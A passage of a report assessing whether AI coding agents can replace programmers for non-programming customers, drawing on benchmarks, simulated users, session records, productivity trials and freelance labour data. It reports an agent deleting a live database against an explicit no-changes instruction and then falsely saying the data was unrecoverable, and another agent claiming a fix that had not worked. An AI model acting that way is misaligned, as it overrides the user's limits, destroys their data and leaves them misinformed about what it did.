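For *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Meta collected 11,260 recordings of real sessions in which people had used coding agents. They kept the sessions where they could restore the project to its earlier state, tell what the user wanted and check the result on their own computers. They dropped sessions that depended on outside systems or in which the user had written most of the final code. This left 109 tasks, about 1% of the sessions, so the tasks are realistic but not a representative sample.

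A new agent may make different mistakes from the original one, so the original user's messages can't just be replayed to it. Wu and colleagues therefore worked out from each session what the user wanted and what had prompted each message. After every turn, the simulated user gets a summary of what the new agent has done. The simulated user normally stays silent, but it can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or tell the agent to look at something outside the project. If the original user complained about a missing feature that the new agent has already built, the simulated user has no reason to complain.

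A separate model then checks the finished code against a list of weighted goals, fixed in advance. If the goals that the code meets carry at least 85% of the weight, the run succeeds. Wu and colleagues also count how much the user had to push:

User correction = explicit corrections + 0.2 × nudges

A nudge is a message that suggests doubt without saying that anything is wrong, such as "Are you sure?" A user who corrects the agent twice and nudges it once would score 2.2. New requests don't count, because wanting something more doesn't mean the agent did anything wrong.

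Each of seven models attempted every task twice:

| Model | Successful runs | Tasks solved in both runs | Corrections per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 2.17 |

The best model needed a little over one correction per task and still failed in 37% of its runs. Wu and colleagues published these results in June, and better models have come out since, so the current success rate is probably higher.

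Across the seven models, the correlation between success and corrections was −0.92, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Stronger models therefore saved their users some effort, which is partly inevitable because an agent that makes fewer mistakes leaves less to correct. The saving was modest, since the best and worst models differed by 23 percentage points in success but by less than one correction per task. A low number of corrections can also mean that the user missed mistakes.

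When a first attempt fails, starting over is often worthwhile, but the second attempt will usually fail too. Opus 4.8 solved 52% of the tasks in both runs. If success were purely a matter of luck, that figure would have been 0.63², or about 40%, so the model tended to succeed or fail on the same tasks. It must have solved another 22% exactly once, because its average success rate was 63% and 52% + 22%/2 = 63%. When one run failed, the other therefore succeeded about 30% of the time (11%/37%).

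The code from the original sessions passed the same check on 73 of the 93 tasks (about 78%) where Wu and colleagues could extract it. Coding agents had done much of the work in those sessions too, so this isn't a human programmer's score. A model could also score higher, because some of the original code was incomplete or wrong. In addition, about 35% of the goals that this code missed were things finished code can't show, such as explaining a change to the user or finding the cause of a fault before editing. The 15-point gap between Opus 4.8 and the original sessions is therefore weak evidence of how a model compares with a freelancer.

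### How much depends on the customer

Deng and colleagues directly tested how the customer affects the results. They made 30 long tasks, with about 20 subtasks each, and had all 13 models do them with four types of simulated user based on SWE-chat. The figures below are averages over the models. User confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the simulated user updates as the work goes on.

| Type of user | Tests for requested features passed | Messages from the user per session | User's confidence |
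|---|---|---|---|
| Non-coder | 23.0% | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Product manager | 30.5% | 7.8 | 60.1 |
| New developer | 35.6% | 25.8 | 67.9 |
| Software architect | 78.5% | 25.9 | 42.3 |

On the same tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 93.6% of the tests with the architect and 28.4% with the non-coder, so the models could write most of this software when they had the right help. The number of messages can't explain the difference, because the new developer sent as many as the architect and got less than half the pass rate.

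Deng and colleagues also gave 11 of the models all the requirements at once, with no user to talk to. The models passed an average of 60% of the tests this way, compared with 76% when they worked with the architect and 22% when they worked with the non-coder.

This result is weaker evidence that customers still need a programmer than it looks, because several features of the test exaggerate the difference. The simulated non-coder is based on only 27 real sessions. Deng and colleagues also made it change direction and sometimes insist confidently on a wrong solution, partly to distinguish it from the product manager. In the real sessions, however, non-coders kept to a stable goal about three and a half times as often as users in general.

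The model playing the users could run the hidden tests, and the architect was the one who checked everything systematically. The architect's corrections therefore probably drew on test results that no real architect would have had.

The tests also cover things a non-coder would be unlikely to ask for. In one task, which involves the charting library Matplotlib, the user complains that the dates along the bottom of a chart look squashed. The full task requires particular settings for the weight and style of the lettering, with six default values for the axis labels. A non-coder could be happy with the chart even if the agent failed those tests.

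In that task, the non-coder thought the text was too small and asked Opus 5 to enlarge it. Opus 5 found that the spaces had disappeared, explained that larger text would be just as cramped, and fixed the spacing once the user agreed. Later, the user asked it to replace foreign month names with English ones and remove unusual symbols, all without checking back. Opus 5 stopped anyway, because every option it saw would either delete the user's data or remove a working feature. The clinic's programmer raised the same kind of objection about the late fee. This example shows that a model can raise such objections too, but a single conversation can't show how reliably it will do so.

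The confidence figures are worrying, though they come from a model, not people. The simulated non-coder was more confident in its software than the architect was in its own, although the non-coder's software passed less than a third as many tests. Real customers who behaved this way would accept software with serious faults.

### Whether simulated customers behave like real ones

Wu and colleagues checked their simulated users by showing four people pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with a simulated user, and asking which was real. Across 312 judgments, they picked the simulated one as real 46% of the time. The margin of error (40.5% to 51.6%) includes the 50% expected from guessing, so they couldn't reliably tell the difference.

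A simulated user can sound human and still do things that real users don't. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared six simulators with 351 real sessions in which people asked agents for web apps, games, designs and other products. In one session, a real user wanted an adjustable aiming mark for a video game and complained that its colour wasn't updating. The simulated version of this user named the faulty calls in the code and told the agent which file to fix first. Simulated users running on the same model put code in their messages 3.46 times as often as the real users did, which meant they were doing part of the agent's debugging.

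Simulated users could also be too easily pleased. Another real user had asked for a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent made both images, while a second delivered only instructions for generating them with another tool. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether existing quality checks would detect such faults. They altered a simulator in ten ways, for example by making it approve broken work, pursue a different goal or favour one agent, and looked at whether each set of checks gave it a lower score. The checks from SWE-Together and one other project each caught six of the ten faults, those from a third project caught five, and a fourth set caught none. None of the four caught the simulated user favouring one agent. When every simulated user in a group approved broken work, SWE-Together's checks were no better than chance at telling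 that group from a normal one. Zhou and colleagues also designed new checks, which caught all ten faults.

Zhou and colleagues applied SWE-Together's checks to a different simulator, so their results don't prove that SWE-Together's own simulated users had these faults. But the results do mean that a good score on those checks can't rule the faults out. The annotators' judgments can't rule them out either, because the annotators were deciding which user seemed real. A real person might easily write "perfect", so the annotators couldn't tell from that word that the images were missing.

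Simulated users were more useful for comparing agents. Zhou and colleagues had each simulator rank nine agents and compared the result with a ranking based on real users' reactions. They measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of agents that the two rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Nine agents make 36 pairs. The best simulator scored 0.67, which, if there were no ties, means that it ordered 30 of the 36 pairs correctly. The simulator with the best overall score for realism and usefulness scored 0.44, or 26 pairs. That is good enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one in most cases, but it doesn't make an agent's exact success rate trustworthy.

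### What this means for a customer who cannot program

Models probably do better on most of these tests than they would on the same tasks with such a customer. The simulated users in SWE-Interact have a complete list of what they want and can search the code to see what is missing. They ask for corrections in programmers' terms, such as the exact name of a function. The sessions behind SWE-Together came from people who were already using coding agents on software projects, so the clinic's manager couldn't make many of their corrections either. If simulated users do some debugging, the agent also gets credit for work that a real customer would have left to it.

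Some of the errors make agents look less capable than they are. When hidden tests decide the result, an agent fails if the simulated user approves unfinished work, even if one more complaint would have led to a fix. Wu and colleagues' simulated users see only text, so they can't notice an ugly or confusing screen and ask for a better one. Some simulated customers hold back information on purpose, whereas the clinic's manager would gladly have answered a direct question about what should happen when a patient replies. Hidden tests can also be stricter than a real customer, as they were with scripted requests.

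I don't expect these errors to cancel out. In SWE-Journey, the gap between the architect and the non-coder was 55 percentage points. Even if the unfair features of the test account for half of that gap, expert help would still add far more than the few points that a more forthcoming customer added in SWE-Interact.

 

The results also depend on which model plays the customer. Raghavendra and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 completed 22.7% of the tasks when Opus 4.7 played the customer and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 searched the agent's files four or five times as often and gave more detailed criticism. A customer who can't read code couldn't give that kind of criticism, which is another reason to think the 30.7% figure is too high.

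So a customer who can't program would probably get worse results on the same tasks than the 63% in SWE-Together or the 27% in SWE-Interact. The 23% for the non-coder in SWE-Journey is probably too low for a cooperative customer who knows roughly what they want. None of these figures is an estimate for the clinic, whose program is much smaller than most of the tasks and has no hidden tests for the names of its functions.

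As with the scripted tests, there are no results from human programmers to compare with the models' results. A freelancer given the same vague opening message by a busy customer, who then raised one problem at a time, might forget requirements too.

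## What happens when people build software with models

Researchers based some of the simulated customers in these tests on recorded sessions between real people and coding agents. Records of real use have an advantage over simulations because a real person needs the software, gets tired of explaining, and can throw the result away. But nearly everyone in the large studies is a programmer, so those studies show how much a programmer still does when working with an agent. Testing whether models can replace programmers requires studying people who can't program.

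### What programmers do while an agent works

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public GitHub projects. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that records their conversations with the agents. With each commit (a change saved to the project's history), Entire also records which lines came from the agent and which from the person. The Stanford researchers released the first sessions in April 2026 and had more than three times as many by September.

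These developers are early adopters of a new tool who chose to share their work. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. The worst failures are probably missing, because a session leaves no record if the user abandons everything the agent produced. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. If abandoned sessions made up a fifth of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would be 58.6.

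Even in the recorded sessions, users steered the agents a lot. Sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, make up 69% of the data. In these, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. At about 13 prompts per session, that is roughly six complaints or corrections in an average session, though a few very long sessions may raise the average. In one of the least successful sessions, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's repeated corrections. In another session, the agent said it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that it still didn't work.

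The clinic's manager could have sent that screenshot, but other corrections needed a programmer. One user, for example, pointed out that the agent had overlooked a field in an API, an interface through which programs exchange data. Users were also especially likely to interrupt when the agent had finished planning and was about to write code. The step that ends planning made up 0.1% of the agents' actions but came right before 14.7% of the interruptions. A programmer can read a plan and see that it is wrong before any code is written, while a customer may have to wait for the result.

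Not all pushback is the agent's fault. Baumann and colleagues count it as a correction when the user supplies information that was missing from the request, which happens with human programmers too. An agent could prevent some of these corrections by asking first, but Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Deng and colleagues found a much higher rate in their tests, where Claude Opus 5 asked for something in 55% of its replies, but the two studies probably count different things. Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of a special tool that shows the user a question and some possible answers, whereas Deng and colleagues also counted requests for approval and questions in ordinary text. The true rate of useful questions is therefore likely to be higher than 3%, but users still had to push back after nearly half of their prompts, which suggests that they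 needed the agent to ask more of them.

Of the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in a commit. Users deleted about 30%, and the agent itself rewrote most of the rest. In the April release, 44.3% survived. Better models may explain the increase, but the mix of projects and agents also changed. Discarding two lines in five would waste a lot of work if a person had typed them, but it matters much less with an agent. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, the median cost was $2.71 per 100 committed lines, or about $54 for a program of 2,000 lines. A customer working without a programmer would lack somebody who can tell which lines to discard.

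Agents wrote more than 99% of the committed lines in 41% of the sessions. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February to over half in recent months. Baumann and colleagues call this vibe coding, a label that refers only to who wrote the code. The users were still open-source developers, and they pushed back about as often as users who wrote some of the code themselves. The most common type among them was the "expert nitpicker", who sticks to one goal and sends precise corrections. So agents wrote nearly all of the code for these programmers, who still did most of the supervision.

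The lack of a programmer would probably hurt security most. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for known kinds of security weakness, on the projects before and after each commit. Commits in which the agent wrote nearly all the code introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when agent and user shared the writing and 0.12 when the user wrote all the code.

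Programmers may give agents different kinds of software than they write themselves, so the agents may not account for all of the fourfold difference. A scanner's warning also doesn't always mean that an attacker could get in. But these agents were working for people who could have read the code. One weakness Semgrep found was SQL injection, where a stranger types a database command into an ordinary box on a form and the program carries it out. The clinic's manager wouldn't think to test for this. However, Semgrep found these weaknesses without a programmer reading the code, and an agent could run the same scan before delivering the software. Customers could then be protected by default, at least against the weaknesses that scanners can detect.

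### More code, and somewhat more software

Programmers should finish more software if an agent writes the code and they only have to direct it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much more, using records of over 100,000 developers on GitHub. They paired each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They compared how much each developer's output had changed 21 to 30 weeks later.

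They looked at three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. Interactive agents work alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents work on a task independently and return a finished change. The table gives output after adoption as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools. A pull request is a proposed change that other developers review, and a release is a packaged version for users.

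| Output | Interactive agents alone | All three kinds of tool together |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8.4 times | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 2.9 times | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.1 times | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

Narayanan and Kapoor mix figures from the two columns when they contrast eight times as many lines of code with 30% more releases. The eightfold increase in lines goes with 20% more releases, and the 30% goes with a seventeenfold increase in lines. With either correct pairing, the gap between writing and releasing is even wider.

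Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by a chain of stages in which people still have to do something at each one. Let U be the factor by which the supply from the previous stage grows, H the factor by which human effort at this stage grows, and Y the resulting growth in the stage's output. With the values that best fit their data on autocomplete, the relationship is

Y = (0.75 × U⁻³ + 0.25 × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

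Suppose human effort stays the same, so that H = 1, and the supply of code becomes unlimited. The first term vanishes, and Y can't exceed 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, so reviewers would get through at most 59% more code. There are five such steps between lines of code and releases, so unlimited code could increase releases by at most about 9%. Autocomplete more than tripled the lines of code, and the developers made 10% more releases, close to the 9% the formula predicts.

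Interactive agents, however, raised releases by 20%, about double the 9% maximum that the formula allows for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues find that agents also did much better at the intermediate stages than the formula predicts, and conclude that they help directly with the later work as well as with writing code. The 9% limit is only rough, because the formula treats every stage alike. There is still a bottleneck, but it has been moving towards the end of the chain as the tools improve, contrary to what people often take from this study.

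The data don't show what people were doing at the bottleneck. They might have been reviewing code, working out what users wanted, or waiting for a volunteer to have time. Agents also write longer code than people do for the same job, which inflates line counts, and a release can contain one new feature or twenty. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code but hardly at all among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex, perhaps because the two tools attracted different kinds of people. All of these developers adopted their tools by the end of 2025, so the study provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

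It covers only public projects, whereas most software for a particular customer is private. Review seems to be a bottleneck in private software too, at least at the company described in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). The company, which sells a customer-support platform, set out to double its output and gave its programmers AI tools without spending limits. Its code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026.

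A customer who works alone with a model has no such bottleneck, because nobody reviews the code. The clinic could therefore put a change into use faster than a software company would, but faults that a reviewer would have caught would go unnoticed until patients ran into them.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and similar programs. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and less or hardly at all in the other two. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps have almost no users. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to sell an app, but it is a poor measure of bespoke software, which may be written for a single customer, as the clinic's reminder program was.

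### How much human help counts as help

Google DeepMind has some of the best AI agents and can use them as much as it likes, but Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole. Parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026), in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？*, gives figures from the company for September. AI made 91.3% of the code changes, but only 11.9% of the changes submitted for merging were fully autonomous. For the rest, people still had to set the direction, correct the agent or rewrite parts of the code.

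The 88% isn't a direct measure of how far programmers are from being replaceable, because it depends on where the company drew the line. According to Huxiu, a change is fully autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The clinic's program took five, so it would have counted among the 88% even if the manager had worked through all five with a model and no programmer. The measure counts rounds of instruction whether or not giving the instructions required any knowledge of programming. At Google DeepMind it very often would, since the customer there is usually a researcher or engineer and the software is unusually complex. But some of those instructions must have been ones any customer could give, such as asking for something different after seeing a draft.

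### Timed experiments with experienced programmers

A randomised trial can measure how much difference AI makes, which records of real use can't settle because people choose when to use it. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known such trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

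This result is about tools from nearly two years ago, though people still quote it as if it described AI in general. METR (2026) has since tried to repeat it in a trial that began in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

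METR doesn't trust these numbers much, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for half of their tasks and at $50 an hour, so the keenest users stayed away. The drop in pay from $150 an hour in the first trial probably also discouraged some. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

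Suppose, for example, that a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each, which AI shortens by 5%, and one that takes twenty hours, which AI cuts to two. The ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 19.1 with it, so AI saves about half the time. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 5%.

The study had other problems. One developer didn't complete any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long the task had taken. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than it estimated, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much larger. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.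 That fits METR's suspicion about the missing tasks, since developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help.

People's own estimates of the benefit are much higher. Respondents to a separate survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 as it would have been without AI, and twice as valuable in March 2026. They expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. METR thinks the highest estimates are exaggerated.

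Even a perfect trial of this kind would compare programmers using AI with the same programmers working without it. These developers had a median of ten years' experience with open-source work, and many were changing code they knew well, so a tool would have to be very good to help them. The clinic's manager would be comparing the model with a freelancer's bill, or with continuing to phone patients by hand. AI could therefore be well worth using for the manager even if it slowed down every expert in the trial. It could also be of little use to someone who can't tell when it has gone wrong, even if it doubled the experts' speed.

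### People who cannot program

The large studies leave out almost everyone who isn't a programmer. Demirer and colleagues required every developer in their main study to have been active on GitHub at least eleven weeks before adopting an AI tool, partly to exclude people who had opened an account just to try one. That was sensible in a study of programmers' productivity, but it removes the people whose experience bears most directly on whether models can replace programmers. Some of them may have built the new apps in the marketplaces, where their work can't be told apart from a programmer's.

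Individual cases at least show what is possible. In February 2025, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times who can't write code, described building several small tools by telling an AI what they should do. One of them, LunchBox Buddy, suggests what to pack for a child's school lunch based on a photograph of the contents of a fridge. Another checks whether a piece of furniture will fit in the boot of the family car. Roose was the customer, user and tester, with no programmer involved, and the tools were good enough to use. This meets this report's definition of successful role replacement, though only for very small software.

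These tools were also built under very favourable conditions. The person who wanted them could see at once whether they worked, nobody else depended on them, and a bad lunch suggestion does no harm. They held no one else's data and didn't need years of maintenance. The clinic's program is not much harder to write, but it holds hundreds of patients' names and phone numbers.

Lovable, a software company, has a product that builds web applications from descriptions in plain language. In spring 2025, security researchers examined 1,645 applications made with it and found that 170, about one in ten, let outsiders read information from their databases, including people's names and email addresses. One of the researchers worked for Replit, a competitor, which is a reason to check the finding but not to dismiss it. The leaky applications appeared to work, but they lacked rules about who may read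 which rows of a database, and someone who has never heard of such rules won't notice that they are missing.

The best-known failure happened on Replit's own service in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for founders of software companies and isn't a professional programmer, had spent more than a week building an application with Replit's agent and posting about it online. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him that the data could not be restored, but he was able to recover it.

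A freelancer might have deleted the database too, but any competent programmer would have kept a separate copy for experiments so that mistakes during development couldn't affect the real records. A competent programmer would also have known to try restoring those records, whatever the agent reported. Lemkin's instruction was clear, but it failed because nothing in the system enforced it. A customer who can't program has no easy way to find out whether the system enforces an instruction or the agent can ignore it.

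Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the service would automatically keep development and live databases apart. Replit took this precaution only after a customer lost data, but customers now benefit from it without having to know it exists. By adding such precautions one at a time, the companies that run these services could take over much of what a programmer contributes to small projects.

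The Lovable and Replit cases involved models far behind today's, and neither provides a failure rate for current ones. A handful of cases also can't show how many people quietly gave up on a project, or how many of the finished programs still worked a year later. They do suggest that in 2025 customers could get models to fix the faults they saw, but missed the ones they didn't know to look for.

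## Whether customers are hiring fewer programmers

If a model could do the whole job for customers like the clinic's manager, fewer of them would pay a programmer. Freelance marketplaces are a good place to look for this first, because customers there hire a programmer directly for a single job. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* adds that freelance jobs are usually well defined and that a company can let a freelance contract run out without paying severance. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* warns that ordinary employment statistics may miss AI's early effects, because employees' jobs mix many kinds of task.

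### Freelance job posts after ChatGPT

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, measured how job posts on a large freelance platform changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They compared posts for writing and coding with posts for data entry, audio and video work, which they expected a language model to affect less. Within eight months, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to the comparison group. The remaining posts were for more complex work and offered higher pay. In an earlier version of the study (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024), which covers 1.2 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, they found relative falls of 30.4% for writing and 20.6% for software, apps and websites.

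The software figure depends heavily on the comparison group. For each type of job, the researchers averaged the natural logarithm of the weekly number of posts in each country. After ChatGPT's release, this average fell by 0.36 for software, 0.24 for data entry, and 0.07 each for audio and video. The three comparison jobs fell by 0.13 on average. Software fell by 0.23 more than that, which is a relative fall of about 21% (1 − e^(−0.23)). Compared with data entry alone, software fell by only 0.12 more, or about 11%. The 11% figure may be too low, because a model can do some data entry too.

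The comparison controls for anything that affected the whole platform equally, but not for a slump in software spending that happened to start at the same time, and technology companies were cutting costs that winter. The models of early 2023 couldn't carry out a whole project, so if ChatGPT did cause the fall, it probably took over small jobs, such as fixing a script.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, studied job posts and bids in a freelance market between September 2021 and August 2023. Posts for the non-programming work most exposed to language models fell by about 21% relative to less exposed work, and the fall in programming posts was not significantly different. Freelancers' bids for the exposed non-programming work also fell by about 21%, but their bids for programming fell by only 8%, so more people competed for each programming job.

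The additional competitors were mostly freelancers already on the platform who had moved towards programming, which paid about 44% more per job. Most of those who moved were already successful. Liu and colleagues think ChatGPT made the move easier by turning plain instructions into code. If so, the model replaced some of a programmer's training, but customers still paid a person to use it.

By contrast, *AI and Jobs* (2023), which compared translation with web development on a freelance platform, found gains for web developers. They completed more tasks after ChatGPT's release and earned more on average, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). This can be consistent with a fall in posts, because as few as a quarter of posts led to a hire on the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, so posts could fall while completed jobs rose. Still, the early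 evidence for software is mixed.

### Upwork in 2026

The newest figures, from the freelance site Upwork, are in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), which compares the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025. Web development's share of all job posts fell by 1.98 percentage points, the largest fall of any category. Mobile development gained the most, 2.27 points, and software testing gained 0.58. Web and mobile design lost 0.68, and small scripts and utilities lost 0.35. Together, these five categories lost less than 0.2 of a point, so clients were asking for different kinds of software work, but its share of all posts hardly fell.

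Scripts and utilities made up only 1.34% of posts in 2025, so the small fall means the category lost about a quarter of its share in a year. These are probably the jobs most like the clinic's reminder program. Mobile development's share grew by about 40%, which fits the surge of new apps in Apple's App Store.

Chin and colleagues also checked whether freelance work declined most where people use ChatGPT most. Between 2023 and 2025, 43 of 63 categories fitted that pattern. The comparison works well for writing but poorly for software. Web development made up only 0.46% of the ChatGPT conversations they sampled, yet its share of posts fell the most, perhaps because people who build websites with AI tend to use coding agents instead. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, and both companies benefit from the conclusion that customers will want models and freelancers together.

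Shares also can't show whether the whole market is shrinking. According to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*, Upwork's active clients fell by 4% to 763,000 in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and the total value of work fell by 3.6%. Upwork said AI was automating simple jobs faster than the company had expected. Its third-quarter revenue was $186 million (Upwork, 2026), about 8% less than the $201.7 million it reported a year earlier (Upwork, 2025).

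Upwork's chief executive emphasised that spending per client had reached a record $5,418, up 8%. This average can rise even if no client spends more. If nine clients spend $1,000 each and one spends $40,000, the average is $4,900. If two of the small clients leave, it rises to $5,875. Some of Upwork's growth among large clients is real, since contracts of $100,000 or more increased by 7% and spending on freelancers with AI skills by 55%. The figures are what one would expect if small clients were starting to manage without freelancers while large ones kept hiring. But they cover every kind of freelance work, not just programming, and Upwork has also lost visitors because people now ask AI assistants questions they used to type into a search engine.

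AI may also be changing what customers look for in the freelancers they hire. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, analysed 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They measured how well freelancers' prices and profiles predicted who got hired. In the occupations most exposed to AI, the importance of education, experience and reputation fell by 7.8% relative to unexposed occupations, while the importance of price rose by 1.1%. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers. Customers who still hire freelancers may see less reason to pay for an expert if they expect everyone to use the same models.

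### Companies that stopped paying freelancers

A fall in posts doesn't show what customers did instead. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracked individual companies' spending using records from Ramp, which manages business spending. The share that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies that had used freelance marketplaces in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

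Stevens estimates that the companies that had relied most on freelancers spent about 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance work. Companies that had relied on them somewhat less spent 30 cents more. This tenfold difference between neighbouring groups suggests that neither number is a reliable price for replacing a freelancer. The AI also may not have replaced the freelancers' work, because a company might have given that work to its own employees or dropped the project.

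The choice of companies also exaggerates the decline. Stevens included only those that had paid for freelance work in both of the first two quarters of 2022. Some would have stopped buying it by 2025 even without AI. A company that commissioned a website, for example, may not need another three years later. The heaviest users of freelancers had spent unusually large amounts in late 2021, so their spending may already have been falling before ChatGPT. And the records don't separate software from writing, design or marketing.

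### Programmers and software developers on payrolls

Most programmers are employees, and US statistics divide them into computer programmers, who mainly write and test code to someone else's design, and software developers, who also work out what to build. If models took over writing code but not the rest of the job, demand for computer programmers should fall first.

The Washington Post reported in March 2025 that the number of employed programmers had fallen by more than a quarter in two years, while the number of developers had hardly changed. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that programming had been shrinking for much longer, so AI can at most have accelerated the decline. There are also more than ten times as many developers as programmers, and some of the change may be in job titles, because a programmer who gets more responsibility, or just a more senior title, can then be counted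 as a developer.

For software work more broadly, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a study by economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Employment is still growing, but the economists estimate that it would have grown about 3 percentage points a year faster without AI. If employment grew by 2% a year instead of 5%, for example, it would be 6.1% higher after three years instead of 15.8%. There would then be about 8% fewer jobs than without AI, even though total employment had risen.

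The estimate depends on the assumed growth without AI, which nobody can observe. It also leaves out self-employed people, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that some of the missing employees may have started businesses. For example, a programmer who leaves a company to build software for clinics is still an implementer but is no longer counted in these figures.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Some companies have said openly that AI lets them manage with fewer people. Narayanan and Kapoor examined three prominent cases from 2026 and concluded that AI was not the real reason in any of them:

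- In February, the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI made smaller teams possible. Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure, and a data scientist who quit reported "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.
- Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive cited AI, which was producing 65% of new code. An investor had been campaigning for cost cuts, and about 150 of the jobs were in a single division, augmented reality, rather than spread across the programming staff.
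- Intuit, a maker of accounting software, cut 3,000 jobs in May while announcing deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. The press connected the two, but the chief executive denied that AI had anything to do with the cuts and said they were aimed at layers of management and coordination.

The Intuit case is the clearest. At Block and Snap, financial pressure doesn't rule out that AI contributed to the cuts, since a company that has to save money will look for jobs it thinks it can do without. Managers may be wrong about which jobs those are. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of what AI would do, but only 2% had made large cuts because of AI already in use. Programmers can therefore lose their jobs because of AI before it can do their work, so such layoffs are poor evidence of what models can do.

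New York State has tried to collect better evidence. Since March 2025, its mass layoff notice has included a box for companies to tick if technological innovation or automation was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off in the state.

This counts against claims of mass layoffs, but companies may be under-reporting, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Ticking the box on a government form may bring unwelcome questions, whereas crediting AI can make cost-cutting sound like progress to shareholders.

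### Slower hiring and young developers

The absence of layoffs is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies can cut jobs without them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that layoffs are the wrong place to look. Firing people requires severance pay, hurts morale, and loses the knowledge needed to use AI well. A company that loses 10% of its programmers each year and doesn't replace them will have 27% fewer after three years (1 − 0.9³), without filing a layoff notice in New York.

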